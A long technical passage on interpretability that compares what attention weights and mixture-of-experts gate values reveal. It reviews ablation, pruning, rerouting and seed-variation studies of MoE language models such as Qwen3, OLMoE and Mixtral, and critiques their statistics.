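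In their last experiment, they replace each weight $\alpha_t$ with $1 - \alpha_t$, and predictions change. For a 179-word review, the replacements add up to 178. Without rescaling, the output layer receives a vector far larger than any average, so a change in its prediction isn't good evidence that the position of the attention mattered.

#### The same question for experts

Gates are in a better position. Suppose two sets of gate values, $g$ and $g'$, on the same selected experts $S$ give the same layer output. Subtracting one from the other gives

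$$\sum_{i \in S} (g_i - g_i')\, E_i(x) = 0$$

If the selected experts' outputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every difference $g_i - g_i'$ must be zero, so only one set of gates gives that output. This is a derivation from the definitions rather than a finding about trained models, but the dimensions make the assumption of independence reasonable. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 experts per layer, and vectors in MoE language models have far more than 8 dimensions. Even the two small Granite models in Vicidomini's study have 1,024 and 1,536. A longer text gives an attention head more vectors to average, but the number of selected experts stays at 8.

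Linearly independent outputs can still be nearly alike. If two experts return (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), gate values of 0.8 and 0.2 give (1, 0.002), and swapping them gives (1, 0.008). The gate values are identifiable in principle, but the swap changes the output by only 0.006. Mohankumar and colleagues found the same problem with similar hidden states in LSTMs.

When only the final prediction has to stay the same, much of the freedom to change the weights returns. The table counts the dimensions in which the weights can change if the vectors are as independent as their size allows. "Prediction" means a single number, such as the probability of one label or word.

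| Weights | Number of weights | Free dimensions, same layer output | Free dimensions, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM attention, 179-word review | 179 | 0 | 177 |
| One BERT head and token, 128-token text | 128 | 63 | 126 |
| One MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one token | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Malware detector, two selected experts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware detector, all six experts weighted by softmax | 6 | 3 | 4 |

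With the selected experts held fixed, one token has only 7 free gate values in each Qwen layer, few compared with the free attention weights over a long review. But the 48 layers together have 336 free values, and keeping one word's probability constant removes only one of these dimensions. A search for adversarial gates would therefore probably succeed, and its success would be as unsurprising as it was for long reviews. Keeping the probabilities of all possible next words constant would be much stricter and might leave no freedom beyond the tolerance the experimenter allows.

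The malware detector with two selected experts is the exception, because it has only one free gate value and one prediction to match. Any change in the gates changes the probability, unless both experts favour "malicious" by exactly the same margin. Jain and Wallace's counterfactual argument therefore does not apply to that model's gate values, as long as the same two experts stay selected.

### What a gate value of zero establishes

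Softmax attention gives every position a weight above zero, whereas an expert that the router doesn't select contributes nothing at that layer for that token. No attention heatmap supports so firm a claim. The BiLSTM trained to hide its use of pronouns could still have used them even if their attention weights had been zero, because neighbouring positions also carried information about them. An unselected expert has no similar indirect way to affect that layer's output for the token.

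An expert that the router does not select for a token can still affect the result for that token. The same expert may process other tokens in the text, and attention in later layers can carry the results to this one. In the malware detector, each expert has its own summary of the program's graph, and the router reads all six summaries before it selects two experts. The detector ignores an unselected expert's verdict, but that expert's summary still influenced which experts the router selected.

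Hard selection also complicates comparisons between inputs. Vicidomini's method subtracts a model's internal vectors for a false sentence from those for a true one. In a dense model, both sentences pass through the same feed-forward block, but an MoE model may send them to different experts, in which case the difference mixes the outputs of two functions. The two Granite models differed from the dense models' pattern in their routed blocks but not in their attention layers. Vicidomini suspects routing is the reason but did not check how often the paired sentences went to different experts.

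A gate value of zero doesn't indicate what the expert would have contributed if selected. In the earlier example, four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and the router selects two. If the third score rises to 1.01, the third expert replaces the second and takes over its gate value of about 0.27. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new gates is about 0.19, a sizeable change, but the layer's output moves by only about $0.27\,\lVert E_2(x) - E_3(x) \rVert$, which is almost nothing if the two experts produce similar outputs. Attention weights change smoothly with their scores, so a tiny change in the attention layer's input can't cause a jump like this one.

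A large gate value doesn't make an expert indispensable either. Suppose one removes selected expert $i$ and rescales the remaining gates to add up to 1. Let $\bar{E}$ be the weighted average of the remaining experts' outputs. The original output was $g_i E_i + (1 - g_i)\bar{E}$ and the new one is $\bar{E}$, so the output moves by

$$\lVert \bar{E} - y \rVert = g_i\, \lVert E_i(x) - \bar{E} \rVert$$

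Removing an expert with a gate value of 0.7 and a very large output has no effect if the other experts return the same vector on average. If they don't, the gate value determines only one factor of the change. The other factor depends on how much the experts' outputs differ, which researchers have to measure.

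## Removing the most heavily weighted words and experts

The effect of removing a component depends on its weight and on how far its signal differs from the rest, so testing whether large weights mark the important components requires removing some and measuring the effect. Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) runs a similar test on experts.

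### Removing one sentence

Serrano and Smith set a lower standard than Jain and Wallace. They asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of what information those vectors carry about the original words. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero in a trained model, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink to a size that never occurred in training.

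Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic and to predict the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some classifiers apply attention to all the words of a text. Others, called hierarchical attention networks, combine the words of each sentence into one vector and then apply attention to the sentences. For each test text, they removed the item (a word or a sentence) with the largest weight and, in a separate run, another item chosen at random. The table gives their results for hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder, where each item is a sentence.

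| Dataset | Classes | Average sentences | Label changes, top sentence removed | Label changes, random sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb | 10 | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 5 | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 5 | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

On every dataset, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the model's label more often than removing a random one, about five times as often on Yahoo Answers and twice as often on Amazon. But in 86% to 91% of texts, removing the most heavily weighted sentence did not change the label.

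Similarly, removing the top-weighted item almost always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the top weight was larger by 0.4, the two removals often changed the probabilities by almost the same amount.

Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal, so any one of them is enough to identify a question about sports. Removing one of these sentences and rescaling the remaining weights leaves the score unchanged, however large the removed weight was. The same is true of removing an expert whose output matches the average of the others.

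### Removing items until the label changes

If the evidence is spread over several items, removing one of them is too weak a test. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, starting with the largest weight, until the label changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. For comparison, they removed items in three other orders:

- at random;
- by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
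- by that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

Removing words in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ordering them by gradient. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 texts for every one where the attention order did. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

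Attention weights can be a worse guide than gradients or contributions to which item's removal will change a prediction. In a classifier with one score, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is the item's value $v_t$, and the product $\alpha_t v_t$ is the item's contribution. Suppose three items have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0.1, 2 and 1, and the model predicts "positive" for any score above 0.5. The score is 0.85. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, removing the most heavily weighted item raises the score to 1.6, further above the threshold. Removing the second item instead, which has the largest value and the largest contribution, lowers the score to 0.36 and changes the label.

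The comparison favours the gradient in one respect, because the gradient distinguishes evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it, whereas an attention weight has no sign. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might instead mark the items that push hardest towards any class, a pattern their test would not detect.

Attention was also more useful for identifying the single most important item than for ordering the rest. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item ranked first by attention changed the label more often than removing the item ranked first by the gradient. The gradient ranking's advantage came from texts where the label changed only after several removals.

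Many texts kept their label until a great many words had been removed. In some of the recurrent models with attention over words, the typical text kept its label until almost every word was gone. A heatmap of such a text shows a few dark words, but the model assigned the same label without them.

The encoder made a large difference, as it had in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Labels changed much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still without any encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This supports the view that recurrent encoders copy the signal to many positions, so the model doesn't depend on any small set of them.

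### Removing experts from language models

Serrano and Smith warned that label changes are too coarse a measure for language models, where almost any disturbance might alter the most likely next word. Engmann and colleagues measured the change in loss instead. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats.

They cite Jain and Wallace as a precedent and say that attention weights failed to predict the effect of perturbing the inputs. This slightly overstates the result, because Jain and Wallace found weak but mostly positive correlations between attention weights and leave-one-out scores. Serrano and Smith's experiment is the closer parallel.

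Engmann and colleagues wanted to test the statistics that engineers use for pruning, the permanent removal of experts to save memory. They computed four of these for every expert over a whole corpus:

- utilisation rate, or how often the router selects the expert;
- activation norm, or the size of the expert's output;
- mean routing weight, the expert's average gate value on the tokens that use it;
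- activation standard deviation, or how much the expert's activations vary.

The models were OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts per layer, Qwen1.5-MoE, which runs 4 of 60, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs 6 of 64. The last two also have shared experts, which the team did not alter. The team tested each statistic at five layers of each model, which gives 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, or cells.

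Each cell used 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. At each position, the team ranked the active experts by the statistic, set the output of the highest-ranked one to zero, and recorded the change in loss. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic identifies important experts, zeroing the highest-ranked one should usually change the loss more.

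They reported the difference as Cohen's d, the mean of the 200 paired differences divided by their standard deviation. Because they ran 20 tests per model, they required a p-value below 0.0025 from a t-test. They also required a consistent result from a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to a few extreme positions.

No cell passed, and no effect size reached 0.23. The team then repeated the test using the gate value on the token itself. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the expert with the largest gate value did more damage than removing the one with the smallest (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). If the differences followed a normal distribution, removing the expert with the largest value would do more damage at about 59% of positions. The other two models showed no significant effect at any layer.

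The contrast between this success and the 60 failures is less clear than it looks. In Qwen's last layer, activation standard deviation had an effect of 0.222 and passed the corrected t-test, but the team dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The OLMoE result has a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. Both results pass if the Wilcoxon p-value only has to be below 0.05, and both fail if it has to meet the corrected threshold.

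Engmann and colleagues describe substantial limits to their result. With 200 positions, each confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so they claim only that no statistic was reliably positive, not that the true effects are zero. All three models run between 6.7% and 12.5% of their experts, and the result may not hold for models that run a larger share. The paper comes from a non-archival workshop.

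### An average over a corpus and a weight on one token

Judging each cell separately can hide a weak effect that appears in many of them. Averaging the published effect sizes over the 15 combinations of model and layer gives the following:

| Ranking of the active experts | Positive effects, out of 15 | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 10 | 0.03 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 | 0.06 |
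| Mean routing weight | 8 | 0.01 |
| Routing weight on the token itself | 13 | 0.08 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent within each statistic, but activation norm is negative in only one of 15 cells. If the cells were independent, chance would produce at least 14 positive results about once in 2,000 tries. They may not be independent, and an average of 0.06 is tiny. Still, the size of an expert's output is probably a weak indicator of its importance, and a better one than its average gate value, which is almost uninformative.

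The last two rows show the same quantity before and after averaging. An expert may average a gate value of 0.3 over the corpus because it gets high values on computer code, yet get only 0.05 on a token of ordinary prose. Another expert that averages 0.1 may get 0.4 on that token. Ranking by average would then put these two experts in the wrong order for that token, even if the averages are correct for the corpus.

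Even the gate value on the token is a weak guide to the effect of removing an expert, apparently because a larger change in the layer's output often doesn't have a larger effect on the model's output scores. The team did not rescale the remaining gates, so removing expert $i$ changes the layer's output by exactly $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the expert's weighted norm. Across Qwen's 60 experts, routing weight correlated with this norm at 0.56 to 0.74, depending on the layer, partly because the gate value is a factor in it. The correlation between the size of the change and its effect on the model's output scores was much weaker, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others tested. In OLMoE, this second correlation became strong only in the last layer, which is also where the gate value predicted the loss.

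Utilisation rate may still matter for pruning despite its weak result in the audit, because the total damage from deleting an expert is the number of tokens that use it times the average damage per use. Suppose deleting either of two experts does 0.01 nats of damage per use, but one serves 10% of tokens and the other 1%. Deleting the busier one does ten times as much total damage. The audit compares experts only at tokens where both are active, so its result doesn't reflect this difference.

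### How many experts one layer can lose

Engmann and colleagues attribute the success of pruning to redundancy. If a layer can lose almost any of its experts, almost any method of choosing which to remove will look good. To test this in OLMoE, they removed the active experts at one layer in order of gate value, largest first, until only one of the eight remained. The table gives the mean rise in loss over 500 positions, in nats.

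| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the right next token by about 8%, and a rise of 0.431 lowers it by about 35%. Most positions in layer 15, the last layer, were barely affected too, with a median rise below 0.02. A minority of tokens made the mean high. For the worst 5%, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which divides the probability of the right token by about 14.

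The result shows that OLMoE can do without most of an early layer's expert output when it predicts the next token, perhaps because later layers make up for the missing output. It doesn't show "redundancy" in the sense that the experts duplicate one another. The remaining expert can't take over the work of the other seven, because it has the smallest gate value and the team did not rescale it. Even if all eight experts returned the same vector, at most an eighth of the output would remain. An early expert could also matter for later tokens, which read its result through attention, but the team measured the loss only at the position where they removed the expert.

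By contrast, *Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?* (2026) found that experts in later layers of Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-MoE were generally more alike than those in earlier layers. Both findings can be true, because several similar experts may together produce an output that the model depends on.

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test on DeepSeekMoE, keeping only the most heavily weighted of its six active experts. They report a 5% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They also found that the token's vector after a layer was nearly the same with one expert as with six (cosine similarity of up to 0.95), and concluded that the top expert accounts for most of the six experts' combined effect.

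The similarity is weak evidence for that conclusion. Both vectors include the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. If the residual stream has length 10 and two expert outputs of length 2 point in unrelated directions, adding each output to the stream separately still gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The small rise in perplexity is more informative, but the shared experts were still running, and keeping a lightly weighted expert instead might have raised perplexity only slightly more.

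Some experts matter much more than others. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that zeroing the top-weighted expert in one layer of a model cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measured each expert's contribution to arithmetic and found that removing one important expert reduced accuracy about as much as removing the 70 least important. Removing the least important expert raised accuracy slightly. However, these experiments don't show that gate values identify the important experts.

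### Evidence from pruning whole models

How well a pruned model performs depends on which statistic engineers use to select experts, so redundancy does not make all selection methods interchangeable. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on three large models, removing 10% to 50% of the experts in each layer. Choosing which experts to remove by how often the router selects them came last in 43 of 54 comparisons.

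Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, tested four models, including versions of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For general use, their best methods ranked experts by average output size and ignored gate values. These methods beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 4.0 points over 16 benchmarks. The experiment differs from the audit because pruning affects every layer and the router sends each token to its next choice, but the result strongly suggests that the choice of statistic matters.

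Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of gate values by ranking experts separately on general web text, code and mathematics, then comparing the lists of experts to remove. Including gate values in the ranking made the lists overlap less, and including selection frequency reduced the overlap much more. Gate values therefore depend on the kind of text, so including them helps when engineers prune a model for one task and hurts when they want to keep all its abilities.

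Multiplying the gate value by the output size can work well. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) averaged this product over the tokens that use each expert, then removed the lowest-scoring half of experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2. Accuracy on code generation fell by no more than 2%. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also found selection frequency and mean routing score useful, but used them as weights within a larger method.

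Other models can't lose half their experts so easily. In the specialist model that *Less is MoE* (2026) studies, every method that removed whole experts at a comparable rate left at most 25% of the original performance on most text-generation tasks. Redundancy in one layer for one token doesn't guarantee that a model can lose experts across all layers and tokens at once.

Testing experts one at a time also misses their joint effects. Tseng and colleagues measure the damage from removing a set of experts by the squared length of their summed contributions. If two experts contribute vectors of length 0.3 and 0.4 in the same direction, removing each alone gives squared errors of 0.09 and 0.16, but removing both gives 0.49, almost twice the sum. Their method accounts for such joint effects, and its advantage was greatest when they removed 40% to 50% of the experts. Serrano and Smith had moved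 from removing single items to removing sets for a similar reason.

### Selection frequency and gradients in Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B runs two of eight experts per layer, a larger share than any model in the audit. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared two measures of importance for Mixtral's 256 experts, using ten benign and ten harmful prompts. One is how often the router selects an expert. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the router's parameters for that expert, which measures how much a small change in those parameters would affect the loss.

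The two measures gave very different results. Selection was most concentrated around layers 8 to 15, while the gradient was largest in the last few layers. On a typical benign prompt, reaching 80% of the total selection score took about 151 experts, but reaching 80% of the total gradient took only 52. The benign and harmful prompts shared eight of their ten highest-scoring experts by gradient, all in the last four layers, and three by frequency, all in layers 8 to 14.

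Part of this disagreement comes from how Siddiky computed the scores. He scaled the selection frequencies to add up to 1 in every layer, so they can't show that one layer matters more than another, whereas the gradients can. Comparing the two rankings within each layer would be fairer, but he reports no direct correlation between them.

Siddiky also suppressed two small sets of experts, one chosen with each measure, and tested the model on 100 harmful prompts. Both interventions changed some responses, by similar amounts overall, so neither measure was clearly better at finding experts that affect behaviour. He chose the experts because their scores differed between the two kinds of prompt, not because the scores were high, so the experiment doesn't test whether frequently selected experts matter most. It also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen experts, and the two runs without suppression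 differed from each other about as much as suppression changed the results.

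## Sending tokens to different experts

Removing an expert leaves a layer with less output than it had in training. Sending the token to different experts avoids this problem, because the layer still runs the usual number. Researchers have rerouted tokens in trained models to see how the output changes. They have also trained separate models with different routing and compared their performance, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with attention.

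### Other routes through the same model

Yoon and colleagues call the set of experts that a layer runs for a token its route. They tested alternative routes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, as follows:

1. Let the model solve 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and keep one solution per problem that reaches the right answer.
2. At one layer and one token of the solution, take the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
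3. Add random noise to those scores and select the top $k$. Doing this 32 times gives 32 alternative routes, each with as many experts as the standard one.
4. For each route, recompute the gate values, run the rest of the model unchanged, and record the probability of the token that actually comes next in the solution.

They then grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes. These are the results for Qwen3's last layer:

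| Group | Average over alternative routes | Share of tokens | Standard route is the best of 33 | Probability, standard route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

By chance, the standard route would be the best of the 33 about 3% of the time. On confident tokens it was best about half the time, so the router's choice tracks usefulness there, but the best route added only 0.2 points. The difference is small partly because a token counts as confident only if the alternative routes also do well. The size of the confident group is more informative. For almost four in five tokens, the right token still had an average probability above 90% when the last layer was rerouted. This resembles Jain and Wallace's result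 with shuffled attention weights, and it has the same weakness, because probabilities near 1 can barely change even when the underlying scores do.

On fragile tokens, the standard route was almost never the best, and the best sampled route raised the probability by 20.4 points. The gain was smaller in Qwen3's first layer (11.4 points) and middle layer (12.8). In the last layers of the other models, it ranged from 11.8 points in GPT-OSS to 24.9 in DeepSeek. OLMoE's router did somewhat better than the others, choosing the best route for 23.9% of ambiguous tokens and 6.4% of fragile ones. OLMoE's last layer is also the only place where Engmann and colleagues found gate values predicted the damage from removing an expert.

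Jain and Wallace's adversarial search looked for attention weights that were very different from the model's own but gave the same prediction. Yoon and colleagues ask whether another route would have given a better prediction, and they don't try to make the routes as different as possible. A poor route counts against the claim that the router picked expert 57 because that expert was best for the token, but it is no evidence that the gate values misrepresent the computation, since the model did use the experts on that route.

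### Could the router have known better?

Some of the 20-point gap comes from hindsight. Yoon and colleagues pick the best of 32 routes after seeing which token came next, and that route will look good even if nobody could have predicted it would be the best. If the probabilities vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 random draws will average about 61%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the next token was itself a lucky choice.

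The 0.8% figure is also weaker evidence against the router than it looks. The alternatives are noisy versions of the standard route, so some probably do better and others worse, which would rarely leave the standard route as the best or the worst. On fragile tokens, the standard route ranked in the top ten of the 33 routes 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The router may still be much better than choosing at random from all 128 experts, which this experiment doesn't test.

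There is nevertheless a reason to expect poor choices on some tokens. Let $C$ be the loss at a token and $y$ the layer's output. For a small change in expert $j$'s score that leaves the selection $S$ as it is, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j\, \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) \ \text{ if } j \in S, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

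Raising a selected expert's score moves the layer's output towards that expert's output, and training raises the score if this lowers the loss. An unselected expert produces no output for the token, so the prediction loss on that token gives the router no information about that expert. The router can learn about it only from tokens that are sent to it.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could do better by retraining only the last-layer routers of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, using about 2,200 correct solutions for each model. When a sampled route lowered the loss on a hard token, training raised the scores of experts that were only in the better route and lowered the scores of experts that were only in the worse one. The updated models did slightly better on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, when allowed several attempts per problem.

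Yoon and colleagues present this as a check that better routing is possible, not as a practical method. Their published averages suggest that the new router closed little of the gap. On solutions written by the original model, it raised the average probability of the next token from about 89.6% to 89.8%, while always taking the best sampled route would have given about 93.6%. Either a linear router trained this way can't select most of the better routes in advance, or much of the gap existed only because the best routes were chosen with hindsight.

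Route choice can have a much larger effect on a fixed model's output. *E-MoE* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once. When the model generated text in one pass and drew its experts at random from the router's probabilities, the text had a perplexity of 626. When it always took the highest-scoring expert, with the same weights, perplexity rose to 1,080. The random draw helps here because it lets the model capture dependencies between tokens that it fills in together.

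### Different designs with similar quality

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models with different routing designs on Wikipedia articles. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer. The router converts a token's vector into 64 numbers and selects the experts whose learned vectors point in the most similar direction, an approach called cosine routing.

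The study compared five designs. "Wide" selects 12 experts at once. "Deep" selects four, adds their output to the token's vector and selects again, for three rounds. The other designs are Wide with a learned multiplier on its output, Deep with a different number of rounds in each layer, and Deep with a separate projection for each round. With three seeds per design, all 15 runs reached a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72.

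Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the designs are statistically equivalent, but this depends on the margin they chose. All ten pairs count as equivalent if differences in loss of up to 0.03 nats are treated as negligible, but only five do if the margin is 0.02. The largest difference between two "equivalent" designs was 0.023 nats, while a standard linear router beat the best of the five designs by 0.033, which counts as a real difference. Enlarging the cosine router to match the linear router's size closed two thirds of the gap in perplexity, so most of the linear router's advantage came from its greater size.

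A more serious problem is that these models gain little from routing. A dense model that used the same 12 neurons in each layer for every token had a perplexity of 34.49, in the middle of the range for the five designs. Choosing 12 neurons out of 1,024 for each token therefore improved perplexity by at most 1.6%. If routing hardly helps on this task, different ways of routing are unlikely to produce different results.

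Other studies find small but consistent differences between designs. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports a perplexity of 12.45 with a linear router and 12.57 with a cosine router, and the linear router did better with all three seeds. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes the central router and reports lower perplexity than a standard MoE at all three model sizes tested, with nearly equal computation.

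A study can also fail to find a difference because its measurements are too noisy. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) more than doubled the diversity of expert use in an emotion-recognition model and detected no gain in accuracy. But accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 71.6% across six seeds with identical settings, so a gain of a few points would have been hard to detect.

### Fixed and random routers

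Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest baseline was a model trained with equal attention weights. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) makes the equivalent comparison for experts and finds that learned routing does better than fixed, equal weights on all four tasks, although the benefit is mild. *VR-JEPA* (2026), a video-reasoning system, scored 65.9% with learned routing, 64.8% with random combinations of experts and 63.9% with equal weights.

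Giving every expert in a sparse model an equal weight would mean running all of them, which would eliminate the computational savings. Researchers therefore select experts in ways that training doesn't adjust. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, tested several of these in a model based on GPT-2, with eight experts per layer and two active per token. The table lists their perplexities alongside those of Ternovtsii and Bilak, but only numbers within a column are comparable.

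| How the model chooses experts | Mohamud and colleagues | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear router | 26.7 | 32.76 |
| Frozen random router | 27.0 | 35.03 |
| Choice that ignores the token's content | 34.6 (new random scores each time) | 36.04 (fixed rule based on position) |
| No experts (dense model) | 33.6 | 34.49 |

A frozen random router multiplies the token's vector by a random matrix that never changes. It did almost as well as the learned router in the GPT-2 model. The choice of expert may still matter, because the frozen router responds to the token and the rest of the model can learn to produce vectors that the matrix sends to suitable experts. Mohamud and colleagues' own method has no matrix, instead using eight of the 768 numbers in the token's vector as the expert scores, and it reaches a perplexity of 27.4.

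When experts were chosen at random, regardless of the token's content, the GPT-2 model did worse than a dense one, even though it ran two full-sized experts per token and the dense model ran one block. Random choice is a closer counterpart to uniform attention than a frozen router is, because uniform weights don't depend on the text either. By this test, the GPT-2 model needs routing that depends on the token, but not a separate trained router.

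Mohamud and colleagues recount two earlier results that seem to conflict. Dikkala and colleagues found in 2023 that learned routing beats routing that ignores the data, while Fan and colleagues reported in 2024 that frozen routers can be competitive in some GPT-2-scale models. Both can be true if the benefit comes from making the choice of expert depend on the token. Whether frozen routers remain competitive in much larger MoE models is an open question. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite a related result by Aquino-Michaels on sparse attention, where frozen random gates worsened perplexity by 2.2% at 31 million parameters but did not worsen it at 1.7 billion.

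### The same design trained again

Wiegreffe and Pinter could compare attention across random seeds word by word, because the third word of a review is the same word for every model. But expert 5 in one model may have the same function as expert 9 in another, so researchers have to match experts before they can compare routing across seeds.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, largely avoids this problem by starting every run from the same initial weights and changing something trivial, such as how the training work is split between processes. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. In small models with 16 experts per layer, four of them active, the final loss stayed within the usual variation between seeds. Yet 92% of routing decisions differed from those of the original run. The differences began where two experts had nearly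 tied scores, then spread as the experts trained on different tokens.

The 92% overstates the disagreement, because Xin counts a decision as different if even one of the four experts changes. There are 1,820 ways to choose four experts from 16, so two unrelated runs that used all experts equally would pick the same four about 0.05% of the time. These runs matched 8% of the time. The same problem affects Xin's finding that nearly all decisions differ with 64 experts, 16 of them active, since a match then requires all 16 to be the same.

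Xin suggests that small experts are largely interchangeable, so a token sent to a different expert still gets a similar result. The experiment doesn't test this, because each run trained its own experts along with its own router. The two versions of a model were equally good on average, but they agreed on the most likely next token only 69% of the time, barely more than models trained from different seeds (66%). Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, by contrast, had to reproduce the base model's predictions on each text.

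Routing changes much less within a single run. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that fewer than 25% of tokens changed their top expert between training steps 400 and 600. When Xin made the same kind of trivial change 84% of the way through training, only 15% of routing decisions differed at the end. Runs therefore seem to settle early into one of many workable arrangements.

Some of what the experts specialise in is shared across seeds. *PRISM* (2026) trains a vision model to learn from several existing "teacher" models and, after matching experts across seeds, finds the same broad pattern of which experts serve which teachers. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the 20 words that each expert's output most favours in two runs. In the Wide model, an expert and its best match in the other run shared about five of these words on average, an overlap score of 0.15.

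They describe this as roughly 500 times the random level, but their baseline is for one random pair of word lists. Taking the best of 1,024 candidates raises the overlap expected by chance from 0.0003 to about 0.03, assuming all 32,000 vocabulary words are equally likely. The overlap they found is therefore about five times chance, which is still evidence of similar roles, but much weaker.

### Why equal quality doesn't make routing irrelevant

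Suppose one model sends computer code to expert 1 and prose to expert 2, while another model does the reverse. Both can perform equally well, because each model's experts learned to handle the tokens that their own router sent them. But sending code to expert 2 in the first model would make its predictions much worse, so comparing the two models' scores can't show how much each model depends on its own routing.

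In a real example from Ternovtsii and Bilak, the Deep model chooses experts again after each round, but by the end of training its choices overlap by 97% on average. When they forced the trained model to keep its first choice in all three rounds, perplexity rose from 34.62 to 37.26. That increase is more than three times the range across the 15 separately trained runs. The Wide design never chooses again and performs at least as well as Deep, so a model can learn to do without repeated selection, but a model trained with it depends on it. The intervention also fixed the gate values, so the small change in which experts ran may not account for all of the increase.

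The companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reports the effects of blocking single experts in trained models. Blocking an expert associated with places reduced the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with time reduced the probability of time words by 34%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but that comparison is weaker than it looks because an expert picked at random from 1,024 was almost certainly inactive anyway. Blocking another active expert with a similar gate value would better test whether the chosen expert's role mattered.

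## What the choice of an expert says about a token

A routing record for a text contains entries like "layer 12, expert 2". Unlike the highlighted words in an attention heatmap, these entries mean nothing on their own. Even if the expert strongly affects a prediction, the entry is useful only if someone can describe which tokens the router sends to that expert, and the description also holds for text they haven't checked.

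The statement has to cover a lot of text, since an expert with an average workload in GPT-OSS-20B processes one token in eight.

### One subject or many small ones

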